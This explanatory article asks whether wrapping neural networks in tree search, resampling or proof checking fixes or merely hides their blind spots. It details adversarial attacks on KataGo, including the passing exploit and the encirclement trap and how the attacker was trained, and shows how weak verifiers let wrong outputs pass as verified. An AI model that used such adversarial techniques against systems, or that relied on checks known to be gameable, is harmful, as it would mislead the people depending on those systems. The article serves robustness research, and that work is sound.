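# Does wrapping learned models in search and verification fix or hide their blind spots?

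## What does it mean to wrap a learned model, and what counts as fixing a blind spot?

Many AI systems are more than a trained neural network. Engineers put the network inside a second procedure, which may look several moves ahead, draw many answers and keep one, run an answer through tests, or check it as a mathematical proof. The network is the learned component of such a system, and the procedure around it is a wrapper. Wrappers generally make systems score better. It is less clear what they do to a blind spot, meaning a class of inputs or outputs that a system misjudges systematically, so that a person or an optimising program can learn to exploit it. (A random slip is not a blind spot, since nobody can count on it happening again.)

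KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, normally plays far above human level. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, lost a first game to it badly, then won a second by four and a half points with a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). He also won the deciding game (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo that loses to amateurs. The opponent lets KataGo surround a small group of the opponent's stones, then surrounds the ring that KataGo has just built (*Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's website). KataGo has many chances to save the ring but takes none of them. It lost most of these games even when it examined 10 million positions before every move,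 and it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. A novice can avoid the trap after a short explanation. Something similar apparently still works, though the evidence is a player's remark and not a test. In August 2026 the former champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that deliberately muddled play beats the top programs even when they start nine stones ahead, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026).

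AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, has much the same design. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, adapted its search from the Go-playing line of programs. Its "moves" are steps of a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs mechanically. When the search completes a proof, the standard Lean tool checks the whole proof again, separately, and a further command confirms that it relies only on Lean's three usual axioms. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad AlphaProof proved three of the five problems it worked on and found no proof for the other two. (Provers have since moved on. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a hard undergraduate competition, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).)

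AlphaProof returns a proof only once Lean has accepted it as complete, so when its network misjudges a problem, the search usually uses up its budget and returns nothing. KataGo can lose the game when its network misjudges a position, because it has to choose a move every turn based on the network's estimates.

### Tree search

In both systems the learned component suggests moves and estimates how the game will end. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard form, used in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network takes a board position s and returns a pair (p, v). The list p gives each possible move a probability, which is a guess at where a good move lies. The number v estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain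 win. People often refer to a policy network and a value network, although in AlphaZero and KataGo a single network produces both outputs.

Training ties both outputs to games of self-play. After a game with result z, the program adjusts the network's parameters θ so as to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + λ‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The sum pulls the move probabilities towards π, the probabilities that the search assigned to moves after looking ahead. The λ term keeps the parameters small.

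Looking ahead cannot mean looking at everything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal Go positions at about 10¹⁷⁰, with roughly 250 possible moves a turn. Monte Carlo tree search instead grows a partial tree of future positions, one at a time:

1. From the current position the program walks down the tree it has built so far. At each position it takes the move a with the highest Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)). Here Q is the average of the value estimates found beneath that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried it, and N(s) adds up those counts over all the moves. The constant c sets how adventurous the search is. On the opponent's turns the program picks whatever is best for the opponent.
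2. When the walk arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it once.
3. The new value estimate travels back up the path and updates the averages and counts.
4. After a fixed number of rounds the program plays a move according to the counts, usually the one with the most.

The number of positions that a Go program examines in this way for each move is its number of visits.

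An example shows how much the policy network steers the search. With c = 1 and 100 total visits so far, a move with probability 0.5 and 60 visits gets a bonus of 0.5 × 10 / 61, or about 0.08. An untried move with probability 0.01 gets 0.01 × 10 / 1, or 0.1, so the search will try it fairly soon unless its provisional average is much worse. An untried move has no average of its own, so AlphaProof uses the estimate for the position above, minus a fixed penalty. If the network had given that move a probability of 0.0001, it would take a million total visits for the move to get the same bonus.

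The value estimates matter at least as much. The search takes the true result from the rules only where a branch reaches the end of the game, and relies on the network's estimate everywhere else. Shin's two wins against KataGo lasted 299 and 221 moves, so few branches can reach the end from the middle of a game. In AlphaProof, the network still proposes steps and estimates which branches are promising, but Lean checks every proposed step as the tree grows, and the search discards the invalid ones.

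### Wrappers around language models

A language model usually gives somewhat different answers when asked the same question twice. Resampling uses this variation by drawing answers until one passes a verifier. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes resampling from ranking, in which a scorer picks the best of a batch, and from majority voting, in which the most common answer wins. The word "verifier" is often used for scorers too, and here it means anything that scores, accepts or rejects an output.

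In longer reasoning, the model works on a single answer. It writes out intermediate steps before answering, and may criticise and revise them along the way. OpenAI and DeepSeek, for example, trained their o1 and R1 models to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. Like resampling and tree search, longer reasoning uses test-time compute, which is computation done when the model is used rather than when it is trained.

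These methods look quite different on the surface, and engineers combine them freely. The difference that matters for blind spots is the source of each method's verdict.

Often the check comes from another learned judgement. Longer reasoning is an example unless the model uses an outside tool, because the same network writes both the argument and the criticism of it. Other examples are a reward model, which is a network trained to score answers, and a second language model acting as judge. Tree search in Go is mostly an example too, for the reason given above. The worry in all these cases is a shared error, a mistake that both the model and its checker make on the same input.

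Unit tests check a program on a finite set of examples. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that recognises leap years and tests it on 2023, 2024 and 2028. A function that only checks for divisibility by four passes all three tests but wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. Running the tests doesn't require trusting a network, but they establish nothing directly about the years they leave out. If a language model also wrote the tests, the result still depends on its learned judgement about which examples to check.

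A proof checker accepts a proof if every step follows and rejects it otherwise. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof, regardless of how it was produced. A network that proposes bad steps, however many, therefore can't make a false theorem provable.

The leap-year function is an example of a false positive, a wrong output that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a correct output that it rejects, such as a valid proof that the checker cannot finish checking within its time limit. In resampling, a false positive is much worse because it ends the search and the program returns a wrong answer as verified. After a false negative, the program just draws another sample. Stroebl and colleagues call a checker with no false positives an "oracle verifier" and give proof checkers as their example, while unit tests and models used as judges count as imperfect verifiers.

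### Average cases and worst cases

Whether a wrapper has helped depends on which inputs it is judged on. Average-case performance is the mean loss over an ordinary distribution of inputs, such as typical programming tasks or games against typical strong opponents. Worst-case performance is the highest loss on any input an attacker could bring about. Even a severe failure hardly changes the mean if it is rare enough, but an attacker can produce it every time.

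In a two-player game, a program's worst case is measured by its exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent gains against it than against perfect play. Go is too large for anyone to calculate this, but a successful attacker gives a lower bound. Wang and colleagues looked for a circle of results in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats an amateur and the amateur beats the attacker. This would suggest that the attacker has found a particular weakness in KataGo and is not just the better player. Ratings from ordinary matches would not reveal that weakness.

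*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) breaks worst-case strength into three more practical questions. Can anyone make the program commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid? How much computation does it take to train an attacker that wins? Can the program overcome its weaknesses efficiently by computing for longer during play? A program can be robust by one of these measures but not another.

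The measured worst case also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. In the Go studies, the attacker can run the victim's network on any position but cannot see its weights, and it must win by legal moves. Attacks can also be fixed or adaptive. A fixed attack was built against an earlier version of the system and reused unchanged, while an adaptive attack is designed or trained against the current system, including its wrapper and defences. If a fixed attack fails, the defenders have blocked that attack but may not have fixed the weakness it exploited.

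### Removed, reduced, moved or hidden

Four things can happen to a blind spot when engineers wrap or repair a system.

A blind spot can be removed. An early version of the attack on KataGo tricked it into passing when a pass would end the game in defeat. Wang and colleagues stopped this with a hand-written rule that forbids passing until a pass can no longer change the result. The network may favour that pass as strongly as before, but the rule stops the program from playing it. This removed one blind spot, but the same program still lost to the encirclement.

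A blind spot can be reduced, making it rarer or harder to trigger. With more visits, for example, the encirclement succeeds less often but still sometimes works.

A blind spot has moved if it is now in another part of the system. For example, even if a proof checker rejects every faulty argument, a system that mistranslates the problem into formal language can still produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one somebody intended.

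A blind spot is hidden if it is still present but the usual tests no longer reveal it. Stroebl and colleagues used a small set of unit tests to choose among programs, then measured the chosen programs with a larger set. They point out that the faults they found would have been invisible if they had used the small set for both steps.

Telling whether a blind spot has been fixed or hidden takes at least two kinds of observation, one from the tests developers normally run and one from inputs new to the system, such as held-out tests or an adaptive attack.

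| Outcome | On the usual tests | Under held-out tests or an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | The failure is absent | It stays absent, however hard people try |
| Reduced | The failure is rarer or absent | It returns, but less often or at a higher price |
| Moved | The failure is absent from the part that had it | A failure with the same effect turns up in another part |
| Hidden | The failure is absent | It returns about as easily as before |

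A removed blind spot and a hidden one give the same result on the usual tests, so a clean score there cannot distinguish them. Sometimes an argument from the code can, as with KataGo's passing rule. Otherwise, the claim that a blind spot was removed depends on failed attempts to break the system, and it is only as credible as those attempts were serious.

The outcomes can also overlap. A wrapper that makes a failure rarer also makes ordinary testing less likely to find it, so it both reduces the failure and partly hides it. Whether a failure counts as moved or removed also depends on what the system includes. If the system is only the prover and Lean, the final check catches faulty proofs and the failure counts as removed. If the system also includes the person or program that translates an English question into a Lean statement, the check does not cover that translation. For the 2024 Olympiad,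 human experts translated AlphaProof's five problems by hand.

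## Why can search correct a model's errors, and why can it seek them out?

Search can correct a network by reaching positions that are easier to judge than the one on the board. A network may misjudge a position two moves before checkmate, but at the checkmate itself the rules give the result, and the search carries that result back up the tree. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) gives an example from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program with AlphaZero's design. White could force mate in two by sacrificing the queen. The policy network gave the sacrifice a probability of 16% and a knight move 61%. The search switched to the sacrifice after 11 positions and found the mate after 15.

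The search doesn't always have to reach the end of the game to correct an error. In another of their positions, the policy network gave 50% to a losing pawn move and only 21% to the winning one. But the value network put White's chances at 18% after the losing move and 90% after the winning one, and the search settled on the winning move within a few positions. The value network could make up for the policy network's mistake only because it didn't share it. In the encirclement attack on KataGo, the value estimates stayed wrong until shortly before the capture, so for most of the game the search couldn't reach a position that was evaluated correctly.

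The further ahead an error shows, the more positions a search must examine to find it. Suppose an error does not show until 20 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and the search considers three moves in each position. There are then 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, lines of play. A search of 10 million positions covers this tree to a depth of 14 moves, and a search ten times as large gets only about two moves further.

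Good guidance greatly reduces the number of lines a program has to search. To prove that one side wins, the program needs only one good move for the winner at each turn, but it must check all three of the loser's possible replies. That leaves 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, lines. The search gets near that figure only if the policy network puts the right move first almost every time, and the blind spot may be in that network.

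### How a low probability starves a move

AlphaZero and KataGo choose which branch to examine next by the rule given earlier, PUCT ("predictor upper confidence bound applied to trees"), which picks the move with the highest Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)). In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, Wu (2019) points out that if every move looks equally good, the visits end up roughly proportional to the probabilities P(s,a). *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) makes the more general point that the rule approximates a compromise between following the value estimates and staying close to the policy network.

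Under Wu's settings for KataGo, the search can take many visits to try a move to which the network gives a low probability. The constant c is 1.1, and an untried move starts with the value of the position above it minus a penalty of up to 0.2, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Suppose the network puts nearly all its probability on one move, whose value stays constant during the search. An alternative with a probability of 1% then gets its first visit after about 500 visits to the position. At 0.1%, the first visit comes after about 35,000, and at 0.01%, after about 3.3 million.

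One visit may not be enough either. Many refuting moves look bad at first, for instance because they give up material. If a reply has a probability of 0.1%, looks 0.5 worse than the favourite when the search first tries it, and its estimate doesn't improve, it gets only six of the position's first 10 million visits. Each visit adds one position to the tree, so the search can follow the line at most six moves deep. The policy network's error delays the first visit to the move, and the value network's error then limits further visits.

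Wu noticed a version of this while training KataGo. A good but unexpected move could get a poor first evaluation and go undiscovered. KataGo therefore adds random noise to the move probabilities and guarantees a minimum number of visits to each move it has tried. Both remedies apply only to moves at the top of the search tree, and the opponent's refutations are at least one level further down. Wu also turned off such exploratory settings in the faster searches that KataGo didn't learn from, so that it would play as strongly as possible.

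Zhou and Riis describe a failure that seems to start lower in the search tree. In a game against Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, Leela Chess Zero missed a forced mate in five, and it still couldn't find the mate after examining more than a million positions. The search did not neglect the first move, which had a probability of 16.5% and which the value network rated almost level with the favourite. A mate in five takes nine moves counting both sides, and three candidates at each turn would make fewer than 20,000 lines, so the program probably examined enough positions but chose the wrong ones. Zhou and Riis say that traditional alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost instantly. Alpha-beta search skips a branch only once it has shown that the branch can't affect the choice of first move, given its evaluations of the positions where each line ends.

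Starvation also occurs in theorem proving. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover that uses a variant of PUCT and bases each proof step's probability on how often a language model samples it. A step that the model never samples isn't in the search tree. As with AlphaProof, this can cause the prover to miss a proof but not to produce a false one.

### How selection favours errors

Search can go wrong through the options it picks as well as those it neglects. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest will on average be too high, because an option is more likely to come top when its value is overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*, but it applies to anything that scores alternatives and takes the best.

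The middle column of the table shows how far the winner's estimate exceeds its true value, on average, when all the options are equally good and each estimate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The last column covers a different kind of error, in which a rare candidate fools the scorer completely. If a fraction q of candidates do this, the chance of meeting at least one in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

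| Options compared | Winner's expected overestimate | Chance of meeting a candidate that fools the scorer, if 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 63% |

The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* that paper (2007) gives figures for three options. The expected overestimate is 0.85 when the true values are equal. It falls to 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart (the original paper mistakenly gave 0.22), and the decision-maker then picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the overestimate is only 0.07.

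Selection usually still helps. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 options is on average 1.77 better than a typical one, and its score is too high by another 1.77. The score alone doesn't show how much of the apparent gain is real.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with what one expected beforehand. In this example, that halves every estimate's distance from the mean, which removes the expected disappointment. But the order of the estimates stays the same, so the same option is still chosen. The remedy changes the choice only if one knows that some estimates are less reliable than others, and nobody knows that when a blind spot is undiscovered.

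Ordinary noise makes the overestimate grow slowly with the number of options, but blind spots behave differently, as the last column shows. If a candidate that fools the scorer outscores all those that don't, the program will pick it whenever it turns up. Someone who tests 100 outputs will probably never see the flaw, while a program that chooses from 10,000 candidates per question runs into it on most questions. Iyengar (2026) proves a general version in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of picking the top-scoring answer converges to the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores, so even excellent scoring lower down the scale stops mattering.

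### The ceiling on resampling

Many verifiers only accept or reject. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability r and wrong ones with probability a. Each draw produces an accepted right answer with probability pr and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)a. Otherwise the verifier rejects the answer and the program draws again with exactly the same odds, so rejections have no influence on which kind of acceptance comes first. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

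pr / (pr + (1 − p)a)

Drawing more samples doesn't change the chance that an accepted answer is right. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 20% of the time, 83% of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right 2% of the time, only 29% are.

By Bayes' rule, passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by r/a, which is 20 here. Odds of 1 to 4 become 5 to 1, but odds of 1 to 49 become only 20 to 49. The factor of 20 applies only once, no matter how many answers the check rejected earlier.

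More samples raise the chance of returning a right answer, but only up to the ceiling. Iyengar shows that this chance is the ceiling multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample. For the 2% model, the chance of returning a right answer is 15% with 10 samples and 29% with 100. A batch of 100 contains a right answer 87% of the time, so by then the verifier is the bottleneck. For this model's ceiling to reach 99%, the verifier could accept only about one in 4,850 wrong answers. If it accepts none, as with a sound proof checker, the ceiling is 100% for any model that is ever right.

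The derivation assumes that the draws on a question are independent, that p, r and a stay the same from one draw to the next, and that the program returns any accepted answer without ranking the accepted ones. For a coding agent that reads error messages, p, r and a do not stay the same. Its next attempt may be more likely to be right, or it may only be more likely to pass.

The formula also applies to one question at a time, so applying it to a model's average accuracy can mislead. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly 40% of the time and the other half never, which still averages 20%. With one draw per question, 83% of accepted answers are right, as before. With unlimited draws, 93% of accepted answers are right on the first half, but none are right on the second, because the verifier eventually accepts a wrong answer to every question. The overall share of right answers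 falls to about 47%. Stroebl and colleagues also found in their experiments that more draws can make accepted answers less reliable.

The share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, *a*, also depends on the model that produced them. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs passed the basic tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The rate ran from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small and weak model, to 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. A rate measured on one model therefore can't be reused for another. The stronger model's accepted answers can still be more accurate, because it gives fewer wrong answers to begin with. If it were right 90% of the time, its ceiling would be 97%, compared with 88% for a weak model that was right 10% of the time and had the lower rate of 1.5%.

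### When looking further ahead makes play worse

A tree search selects at every level, whereas resampling selects only once. The search takes the best move for one player and then the best reply for the other, so errors can build up as values pass back up the tree. In the early 1980s, several researchers found that deeper search could make decisions worse, an effect they called pathology. Nau's *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* describes an infinite class of game trees with this property.

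This can happen in a simple game where every position has two moves and a player in a winning position has exactly one move that keeps the win. The program looks ahead a fixed number of moves and evaluates the positions it reaches, with an independent 10% chance of misjudging each one.

With no lookahead, the error would have been 10%. With a lookahead of one move, the search mistakes a losing position for a winning one if it misjudges either of the two positions that follow, which has a probability of 19%. It mistakes a winning position for a losing one only if it misjudges the good move and judges the bad one correctly, which has a probability of 9%. Repeating the calculation gives an error for both kinds of position of about 17% with a lookahead of two moves and about 27% with four.

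In the example, evaluation errors are independent and a position reveals almost nothing about its neighbours. Most real games have neither feature. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found in *When is it better not to look ahead?* that pathology is strongest when there are many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions differ greatly in true value, and when the evaluation can take only a few distinct values. It was not widespread in real games, but it appeared in certain parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

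These results concern minimax search, which assumes that each side plays its best move at every level. Monte Carlo search averages instead, and Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether it can go wrong in the same way. They used UCT, an older form of Monte Carlo search that has no policy network and gives its bonus to moves with few visits. In their artificial games, one move in a winning position always keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with an adjustable probability called the critical rate.

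The experiments used 500 generated games for each combination of settings and searches of 10 to 100,000 positions. At a critical rate of 1, more search made decisions worse regardless of the other settings. At 0.9 the effect was clearest with many moves per position and heavy exploration, and at 0.5 it almost vanished.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that this can happen when every evaluation is correct, if the search explores widely enough. This happens because the search averages the evaluations beneath each move. With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, about two thirds of the positions far down the tree are wins for the first player at the levels where that player moves. This is true beneath both the right move and the wrong one. As the search spreads out evenly, the two averages converge until they no longer show which move is better. The proof requires an extreme amount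 of exploration, but the effect appeared at much lower settings in the experiments.

That limits one remedy for moves the search rarely visits. Forcing the search to explore more gives the refuting move more visits, but too much exploration can hide the difference those visits were supposed to reveal. It is uncertain how far this applies to programs like KataGo, since their policy networks keep the search narrow. Nguyen and Ramanujan found that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9, by Stockfish's evaluations, but they leave open whether the pathology occurs in real applications. They advise plotting decision quality against the amount of search before relying on more search.

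Averaging causes a related problem even where more search would eventually help. A shallow trap is a position in which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. Minimax search finds it as soon as it looks that far ahead. UCT averages the winning reply with the harmless ones, so the position can look safe until the winning reply has had enough visits. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, found that shallow traps are surprisingly common in chess, even in grandmaster games, and that UCT fails to identify them while exploring much deeper lines than it needs to. Better evaluation doesn't seem to be enough. According to *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), UCT plays chess poorly compared with a shallow minimax search even with a high-quality evaluation function.

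UCT finds the best move given unlimited time, but in the worst case the time it needs grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) tested UCT on small artificial trees designed to mislead it, with two choices at each step and 5,000 simulations per search. UCT began choosing the misleading branch once the trees were 10 levels deep.

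Ramanujan and colleagues thought shallow traps were unlikely in Go, which helps explain why Monte Carlo search did so well there. But an attacker can steer the game towards a trap instead of waiting for one to come up in ordinary play.

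## Does tree search protect Go and chess programs from their networks' blind spots?

Estimating a Go program's exploitability requires an opponent trained to beat that particular program. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to train one. If the program's way of playing stays fixed, it is part of the environment, like the rules, and the best strategy in that environment is the best response to the program. The paper's learner searches much as AlphaZero does, except that on the program's turns it uses the program's actual policy instead of assuming good play.

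Wang and colleagues report that this method won 90% of Go games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. They estimate that the 800-visit version plays at a level between that of a top-300 human and slightly above the best humans. The results left open whether enough search to make AlphaZero clearly superhuman would also protect it.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

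Wang and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time and used it to attack KataGo, whose network stayed fixed throughout. The attacker could use the network but not see its weights, which is roughly the access someone has with their own copy of a commercial program. The researchers tracked how much computation the attacker used as well as its wins, because anyone could beat KataGo by training a stronger player for longer, and that wouldn't reveal a blind spot.

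The adversary started as a small network with random weights. It learned from games against KataGo, using only the positions where it was the adversary's turn to move, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. A random network loses to KataGo almost every time, so training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose. In the longer of the two main training runs, the last version of KataGo was then given increasing amounts of search, from 2 visits per move up to 131,072.

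The adversary also searches before it moves. In its search tree, it chooses its own moves by the usual PUCT rule and draws KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy network. This models KataGo perfectly if KataGo plays without search, but underestimates it if KataGo searches. A more exact version runs KataGo's whole search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Wang and colleagues mostly used the first version, so their win rates may understate what an attacker could achieve.

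### The passing exploit

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo running without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary secures one corner and leaves stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo then passes, apparently treating the game as won. The adversary also passes, which ends the game, and under the computer rules KataGo trained on, an area that contains enemy stones doesn't count as territory. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it predicted a win by about 134 points on average, but it lost by about 86 one move later.

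A little search stops this attack. When the adversary used the model of KataGo that takes less compute, it won only 15% of games against KataGo with 8 visits. With the exact model, it won 88% at 8 visits but only 8% at 16 visits, and the attack no longer worked by 32 visits. This is expected because two passes end the game, and the search then gets the true result from the rules.

Search also protects against much cruder attacks. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random. Giving the network as few as 4 visits of search per move made it much harder to exploit.

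With the hand-written rule against early passing, the patched program won all 1,000 test games against the adversary. It was nearly as strong as before in ordinary play, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version with 2,048 visits each. But the rule created a new weakness in positions called seki, where neither player wants to fill the last shared points because whoever does so loses stones. The right move there is often to pass. In one example, the unpatched program passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched program has to play into the seki and loses by 25.5. More search can't help, because the rule deletes the pass after the search has finished. Another adversary learned to set up such positions and consistently beat the patched program, but lost to the unpatched one.

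### The encirclement and its win rates

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found the encirclement. In one game they analyse, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The adversary began its small group at move 20. KataGo built a ring of stones around that group, and from move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

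The table shows how often the adversary won. It examined only 600 positions per move itself.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 100% | 1,048 |
| No search | Unpatched | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | Patched | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 72% | 50 |

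The last two figures are rough, since each comes from only 50 games. The 95% confidence interval for the 72% is about 58% to 84%, so the adversary probably still wins more often than not at ten million visits. The sample games on *Adversarial policies in Go* end with large margins whichever side wins. At ten million visits, the adversary wins by 89.5 to 167.5 points and loses two games, by 127.5 and 282.5 points. It gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it has little left if the trap fails.

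The same search makes KataGo much stronger against ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search it plays at the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits it gains about 1,760 Elo points (a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss), which puts it more than 600 points above the best human. Yet with 4,096 visits it still lost nearly every game to the adversary.

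Training this adversary took about 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of its games against the patched program when that program used 4,096 visits.

### Why so much search helps so little

KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture. Averaging more of these estimates doesn't correct the error, because they are wrong in the same direction. The search therefore has to look ahead to the capture, or nearly that far.

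David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such programs have trouble judging whether a group that connects to itself in a ring is safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this by comparing the network's internal activity on positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. Such rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo probably had few to learn from.

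The adversary also seems to have adapted to how far ahead KataGo could search. About 40% of the way through training, it used a different attack, capturing a large group almost as soon as KataGo made its mistake. This worked well against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Only towards the end of training did the adversary set traps with a longer delay between mistake and capture, and win consistently against more search.

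In two samples of 25 games that the adversary won, Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. The average was 6.4 moves when KataGo used relatively little search and 8.4 when it used ten million visits. By the arithmetic in the previous section, looking two moves further ahead requires much more search, because the number of lines multiplies with each move.

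They also tested whether more search would have saved KataGo in particular positions. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, picked the last winnable position from each of ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. KataGo ranked a correct move first in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. Its opponent in these games was an older adversary that had never trained against more than 256 visits.

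The fully trained adversary's traps were much harder to find. KataGo searched five positions from games it had lost to this adversary with a million visits, this time using a billion visits for each, and chose a losing move in all five. So with a thousand times as much search, KataGo still falls into some of the traps. This doesn't show that a billion visits would usually fail, because the positions came from games in which a million visits had already failed.

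### What search does achieve

Search still made KataGo harder to beat. The adversary's win rate fell as KataGo's visits rose, and in most of the positions Pelrine selected, KataGo found the right move with a feasible amount of extra search. Wang and colleagues conclude that search is a practical way to improve robustness but is not enough on its own.

Some of the fall in the win rate, however, occurred because the adversary saved computation by using a model of KataGo that left out its search. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, the adversary lost nine, five of them after reaching a winning position. When Pelrine and his colleagues had it simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions. Two needed only 10 simulated visits, while one needed 100,000. If the adversary had gone on to win those five games, its win rate would have been 92% rather than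 82%. In a separate test with an earlier adversary, the version with the simplified model won less often as KataGo searched more, but the version with an exact model won every game.

Search also increases the computation needed to train the attack. Finding the encirclement took about 109 times as much computation as finding the passing exploit, probably mainly because KataGo was searching during much of the training. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo but less than 2% as many games, because each game takes more computation to generate when KataGo searches more.

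The attacker does this work only once, but the defender has to search on every move, and ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo's developers later tried retraining the network instead.

### Attacks by people and on other programs

The adversary otherwise plays Go poorly. One of Wang's co-authors, a novice, beat it playing either colour. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

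Two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, which used up to 80,000. Those rates are low, but the adversary was predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network rather than their own, and even the best humans almost never beat these programs.

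People were better than the adversary program at using the attack against other Go programs. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played the encirclement without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot available on KGS, and also won after giving it a head start of nine stones. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched with 100,000 visits. Others have since used the attack against FineArt and Sai. Once the attack was published, a skilled player could use it without training an adversary.

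Checking one program against another would also be unreliable, because several separately trained programs share the error and the second might well misjudge the ring as badly as the first.

### Consistency checks in chess

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for errors in individual chess evaluations. Nobody can say for certain how a superhuman program should evaluate a difficult position, but some pairs of positions must have the same value. If a program gives them different values, at least one is wrong.

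They ran four checks on Leela Chess Zero:

- *Board transformations:* without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- *Position mirroring:* if White and Black swap their positions, the player to move should have the same chances as before.
- *Forced moves:* if a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the evaluation.
- *Recommended moves:* playing the move that the program itself considers best should hardly change the evaluation.

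Leela searched 400 positions per evaluation, enough for superhuman play. On its scale of −1 to +1, a gap of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of expected score. The table gives the share of tests in which the two evaluations differed by more than each amount.

| Check | Tests | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
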